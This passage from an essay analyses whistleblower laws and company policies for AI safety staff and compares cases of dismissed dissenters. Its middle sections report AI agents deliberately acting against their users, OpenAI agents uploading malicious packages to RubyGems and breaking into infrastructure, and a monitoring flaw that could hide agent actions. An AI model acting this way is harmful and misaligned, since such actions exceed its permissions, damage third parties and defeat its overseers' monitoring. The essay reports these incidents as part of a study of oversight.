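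Unlike the American laws, the directive protects people who go to the press if the authorities failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation. Miceli and colleagues found that no American state named the media as a proper recipient of a report, and that Britain and Australia protected disclosures to the media only in narrow circumstances.

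### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would protect them in reporting any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
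- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

The employee would need only to have reasonably believed that the problem existed. An employee who won would receive reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill uses the same procedure and burden of proof as the aviation law. If the Labor Department had not decided a complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to a jury.

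The bill protects warnings to Congress, regulators, law enforcement and people inside a company who have authority to act, but not warnings to journalists or to third-party evaluators such as METR. Its provision on theft would probably have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board members about foreign spies, but it would not have covered the document of safety ideas that he sent to outside researchers.

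That limit also affects contracts. Under the bill, no agreement can waive the rights it creates, so a company could not use an exit contract like OpenAI's to stop a former employee from going to a regulator. But those rights do not include speaking to the public. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's contract, and the bill would not have protected his equity if the company had taken it because he criticised it in a newspaper.

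Congress has not enacted the bill. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to the responsible committee in support of it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley also tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

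By then, the defence bill was the best remaining chance to pass the whistleblower terms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that members of Congress were still pressing for changes to that bill on another subject, chip exports. If the final version leaves out the whistleblower terms and Congress does not pass Grassley's bill separately, Grassley's bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

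*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, is part of a proposed package that would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models, including California's, with federal rules. In September the act's sponsor was still hoping for a hearing on it. If Congress overrode SB 53 without passing an equivalent, AI safety staff in California could lose the protection they gained in January.

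### What the companies promise

OpenAI's internal *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in January 2026, is broader than any of the laws in one respect. It protects any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, other people or society, even if the concern doesn't involve a violation or a catastrophe.

| Protection | People covered | Legal dangers covered | Who may receive the warning |
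|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety-risk staff at developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks only | State attorney general, federal authorities, people in the company with authority to act |
| EU directive | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | None unless a breach of EU law is involved | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the press |
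| Federal bill (not enacted) | Current and former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people in the company with authority to act |
| OpenAI's policy | Employees, interns, contractors and other staff | Any good-faith safety concern | The company and government bodies |

OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days, investigate it and give an update within 30 days. About a month after closing certain cases, it may also check whether the person who made the report has suffered retaliation. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. Under the policy, this check is not a formal investigation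 and has no deadline.

One reason for the difference is that safety staff often disagree in good faith about how risky a model is, and an investigator cannot settle that by interviewing witnesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced the same difficulty but still required managers to answer some objections in writing, while OpenAI promises in its policy only to tell people when the review is over.

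The policy is also relevant to the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. It lists using unapproved communication channels and disclosing confidential information to third parties without authorisation as misconduct. OpenAI had therefore written down rules of this kind more than eight months before it dismissed them, which supports its claim that clear policies existed. But the policy does not specify which conversations with an outside evaluator are authorised, and the three researchers asked for clear rules on that point.

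OpenAI's policy defines retaliation to include subtle penalties, such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employer needs to be able to criticise poor work by someone who has raised a concern. But retaliation would also be easiest to disguise under this exception, and the policy lets OpenAI decide whether the feedback was honest.

Other companies' published promises differ in what they cover. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report a possible violation of the code, its policies or the law, so it is less clear whether it protects someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and said that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's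 policy includes no such promise about public criticism, although the company had by then released most former employees from their exit contracts.

### Trade secrets and security

Employers' strongest objection to broader protection is that it could expose information that should stay secret. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of the rival's researchers. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. In its January statement, OpenAI (2026) cited national security as a reason to keep forbidding current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

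A confidential report to the government avoids most of this risk. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But the immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Grassley's bill might not solve this, because it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure. A company could argue that an employee who gave a regulator the secret design of a dangerous but legal model had not acted lawfully.

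LawAI suggests setting up a government office or hotline with experience in handling sensitive information, so employees would also know where to report. The federal bill doesn't create one and instead lets people report to any regulator, law enforcement agency or member of Congress, some of whom may have no secure way to receive the details of an AI model.

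## Do the two conditions predict what happens to dissenters in AI companies?

Martin's theory predicts the most suppression where an interest group has a monopoly on expertise and faces public challenge. AI companies offer a test because both conditions changed between 2024 and 2026. Public pressure grew sharply, while outsiders gained some access to evidence the companies had kept to themselves. So far the two conditions have not predicted well which dissenters lost their jobs, but there are too few known cases to reject the theory.

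### Who can check an AI company's safety claims

AI companies have no monopoly on expertise in Martin's sense, but they control most of the evidence, as Meta did with Instagram. Heidy Khlaaf, one of their expert critics, left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy. Counting the AI researchers who work in industry would therefore be a poor way to find out who can check a company's claims.

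Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that the most advanced work was "invisible to everyone outside the companies".

AI companies have voluntarily let outsiders test some of their models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a report in May, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test some models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time.

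Outsiders occasionally find an incident without the company's help. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers revealed a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public software repository. The researchers could find the attack because the agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to somebody else's system. Outsiders have no such evidence when an incident stays on a company's own servers.

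The inquiry into the Hugging Face hack shows how much a company can control even when it invites investigators in. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

- OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was out of scope.
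- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.
- The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

They also could not run the model mainly responsible for the hack. OpenAI said it had shut off its own researchers' access to that model as well. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the hack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught one, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

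OpenAI was more open than these terms suggest. It invited the investigators back twice when they found gaps in the data, and they reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part.

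The public could check even less of a second review at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents, and the researchers found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not reveal on their own what OpenAI had cut, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

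The terms improved in the autumn. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of the three access levels need the company's approval to publish.

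In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that, depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the staff responsible. According to thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. An employee could therefore use Apollo to point investigators towards a problem, but not to make an unsupported allegation public. This protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also means that an employee whose only evidence is a conversation cannot get the warning out through Apollo.

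### The auditors promised to the White House

In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. It creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

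The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose who examines it.

These auditors could still weaken the companies' control of the evidence if they see enough and can publish what they find. They might also give companies new grounds for punishing staff, because employees can say too much to an outside evaluator. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. According to KJZZ, METR declined to comment on the dismissals. METR may have thought it had no role in an employment dispute, but it also needed OpenAI's permission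 to continue its work.

### How public pressure grew

In 2024 most of the pressure came from former employees, journalists and a few legislators. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by defending the company's approach in a public note. Several senators then gave OpenAI until 13 August to explain its safety practices, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions*.

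The audience was far larger by September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic got 169 million views within days, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Views measure how often a website displayed a post, not how many people read it, but the gap is too wide for that to explain.

Organised pressure grew too. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to Pfeiffer and Huo (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, reported the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. Since the November elections, more than two dozen members of the House have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll at those elections, more than half of voters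 said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. The poll is weak evidence of concern about safety specifically, since someone angry about a data centre's electricity use could have given the same answer. It also cannot show a change since 2024 without an earlier poll that asked the same question.

The Atomic Energy Commission opposed the people who wanted to stop new nuclear plants, but some AI executives have joined the call to slow down AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July 2026 letter on pacing, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. An OpenAI researcher who signed it was therefore agreeing with a senior manager.

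### The cases compared

A company cannot dismiss someone who has already resigned, so a fair comparison has to leave out Leike, Coxon and many of the best-known critics. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* records twelve departures with public warnings. The earliest was the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic, followed by eight departures in 2024, none in 2025 and three in 2026 up to Coxon's. The list omits Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI.

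The table covers people who still worked for the company when they dissented. Its ratings of public attention are rough and describe attention to AI safety in general at the time.

| Case | Who could check the claim | Went outside the company? | Public attention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, early 2024 | Nobody outside | His security memo went to the board; he sent a different document to outside researchers | Low | Dismissed; reason disputed |
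| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | Anyone who used the product | Yes, to the public and regulators | Moderate | Product changed; still at Microsoft in March 2026 |
| Current staff who signed "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Mostly nobody outside | Yes, in a public letter; the OpenAI staff signed anonymously | Moderate | No known penalty |
| Robert Gruendel, Figure AI, 2025 | Engineers with access to a robot | Not known to have done so before his dismissal | Moderate | Dismissed; reason disputed |
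| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, January 2026 | Nobody outside before release | Not known to have done so | Moderate | Dismissed; reason disputed |
| Two unnamed employees, OpenAI, 2026 | Nobody outside | Not known to have done so | Moderate | Warning rejected; no known penalty |
| Staff who signed the pacing letter, July 2026 | Outside experts, in part | Yes, in a public letter | High | No known penalty for signing |
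| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Outside experts, in part | Yes, in public posts | Very high | No reported penalty |
| Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | METR, in part | Yes, in public posts; Balesni and Korbak also talked to outside researchers | Very high | Dismissed; reasons disputed |

Jones warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and harmful pictures. He reported this first inside the company and then to regulators and the public, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI. His case shows an employee can take a complaint outside the company and keep the job. It may have helped that anyone could enter a request and see the result, so dismissing him would not have hidden the problem.

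Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems act as people intend. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). paddo reports that other colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

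Those reports date from the week of the posts, so they show that Hubinger still had his job then, but not whether he or the others have since left or lost influence. His posts were also a mild test of Anthropic's tolerance. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so Hubinger was not contradicting the chief executive. A harder test would be an employee publicly opposing something Anthropic's leaders were determined to do, such as releasing a particular model.

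Four of the nine rows end in dismissal, and those four cover six people. The July letter alone had 1,386 signatories, but signing a letter alongside the company's chief scientist is much safer than telling a board that its security is weak. Dividing six by 1,386 gives a risk below half a per cent, which therefore means little.

Three of the five cases before July 2026 in which the dissenters were named or kept their concerns inside the company ended in dismissal, compared with one of the three later cases. Public attention may have protected the later dissenters, but unpunished warnings seldom become known in years with little public attention, which could by itself explain the difference. The warning from the two unnamed OpenAI employees is a rare exception, and it became public only after the hack they had feared.

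How easily outsiders could check a claim does not predict what happened to the dissenter either. Gruendel's warning about a robot's strength was among the easiest to test, and he lost his job. The "Right to Warn" signatories made claims that were much harder to verify, and none is known to have suffered for signing. Anonymity may have protected them from punishment.

### Two opposite effects of public pressure

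Martin argued that public pressure gives an organisation more reason to punish dissenters, but also that fear of bad publicity restrains it. A company that cared only about its own interests would compare the two:

harm the dissenter could cause × chance that punishment prevents it > cost of punishing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning in a quiet year would cost a company $10 million. Dismissing the employee has a 50 per cent chance of preventing that loss, but would cost $2 million in bad publicity. The company expects dismissal to save $5 million, which is more than the $2 million cost, so it dismisses the employee. After a public outcry, the same warning might cost $40 million and the dismissal $15 million. If the chance of preventing the loss is still 50 per cent, the expected saving is $20 million, which still exceeds the cost of dismissal. If the employee has already told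 the public everything, the chance may fall to 10 per cent. The expected saving would then be only $4 million, against a cost of $15 million, and the company would do better to leave the employee alone.

On this reasoning, public pressure should protect people who have already spoken and endanger those who know something they have not yet revealed. That fits Hubinger, since Anthropic could not have undone his posts by dismissing him. It also fits Balesni and Korbak, who had inside knowledge of the hack and regular contact with outside researchers. But a company that cared only about leaks would behave the same way, so the pattern does not show that OpenAI wanted to silence them. The formula also does not cover every motive, because dismissing someone who has nothing left to reveal can still frighten colleagues who know something they have not revealed.

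The timing of the October dismissals does not separate the two effects. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers about three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when dismissing them was bound to attract attention. If OpenAI had acted mainly out of fear of publicity, it would probably have waited or chosen a quieter penalty. It may have accepted the publicity because it had found a serious breach, or because it thought the researchers too dangerous to keep.

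OpenAI was investigating a leak to an article published on 1 September, a week before Coxon resigned. The surge of attention after his resignation therefore did not prompt the inquiry, although it may have affected what managers did with the results.

A better test would compare how several companies handled the same kind of conduct, such as unapproved contact with an evaluator, in the months before and after Coxon's posts. Coxon's resignation suddenly increased scrutiny of all of them, including companies where nothing else had changed. If pressure mainly makes punishing dissenters more damaging to a company, the companies should have openly dismissed fewer people and used lesser penalties instead, such as removal from a project. Only the companies have the disciplinary records needed to check this.

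### Other explanations

OpenAI's wish to protect its secrets explains its leak cases at least as well as the two conditions do. The company accused both Aschenbrenner and the three researchers of mishandling information. Concern for trade secrets also shapes its dealings with evaluators. Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to AIWI, which did not ask the company for its side, OpenAI also built a tool that searches internal messages and email to identify employees who had access to leaked information.

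Pavel Izmailov's dismissal alongside Aschenbrenner gives this explanation some support. Silicon reports that he had by then moved from the superalignment team to research on reasoning, and he is not known to have complained publicly about safety. That would suggest OpenAI dismissed suspected leakers whatever their opinions. However, Transformer counted him among eight departing employees known for their concerns about safety, so his views may also have contributed to his dismissal. Secrecy also cannot explain the dismissals of Gruendel and Beiermeister, because neither company publicly accused them of leaking.

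Scarce skills may protect some dissenters. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in August 2026 to join METR and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). A company that punishes a researcher like Engels may lose that person to a rival and find it harder to hire others. This could help explain why so many AI researchers criticise their employers openly, which was rare among chemists in the pesticide industry. But OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni even though they were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring AI models' reasoning. Bargaining power may matter more to people deciding whether to resign, since they know they can find other work.

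A planned share offering might make managers want to silence a warning that would frighten investors, or to avoid a dismissal that could lead to a lawsuit just before the sale. Google was already listed when it parted with Timnit Gebru and dismissed Margaret Mitchell, so such disputes can happen without a planned offering. To test whether an offering makes them more likely, a researcher would need to know when each company began preparing to sell shares, which may be long before it announces the plan.

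Differences between companies are harder to dismiss. Of the sixteen anonymous cases that AIWI collected between March 2025 and February 2026, six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. AIWI did not adjust these counts for each company's number of employees or press attention. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. The Future of Life Institute found no reports of retaliation at Anthropic or OpenAI in the second half of 2025.

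A clean record can also mean that nobody was able to report a problem. The institute found no whistleblower cases at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Martin similarly found few in the Soviet nuclear industry. Anthropic has also had unhappy departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that staff constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, though he gave no examples.

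### What would count against each explanation

Nine rows are far too few to choose between these explanations. If companies dismissed 10 per cent of comparable dissenters in quiet periods and 30 per cent under heavy public pressure, a researcher would need about 60 dissenters from each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even that large a difference. The explanations lead to different predictions, though, so a few well-documented cases could still weaken some of them.

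| Explanation | What it predicts next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The two conditions | More punishment while pressure stays high, and less at companies that give evaluators real access | Critics face the same risk whatever the pressure or access |
| Publicity deters punishment | Fewer open dismissals and more quiet penalties | Open dismissals of critics increase while attention stays high |
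| Protection of secrets | Companies dismiss leakers whatever their opinions | A company keeps uncritical staff who broke the same rules |
| Bargaining power | Dismissals fall mainly on people who are easy to replace | Companies keep dismissing researchers whom rivals want to hire |
| Share offerings | Treatment of critics changes in the months before a sale | Treatment stays the same before and after |
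| Differences between companies | Anthropic tolerates critics even when its leaders disagree with them | Anthropic punishes such a critic as readily as its rivals would |

Congress may obtain some of the missing evidence. House Democrats could not force OpenAI to answer their October questions, but they will be able to issue subpoenas when they take control of the House in January 2027. The records of the September leak inquiry would be the most useful, because they would show how OpenAI treated everyone it questioned.
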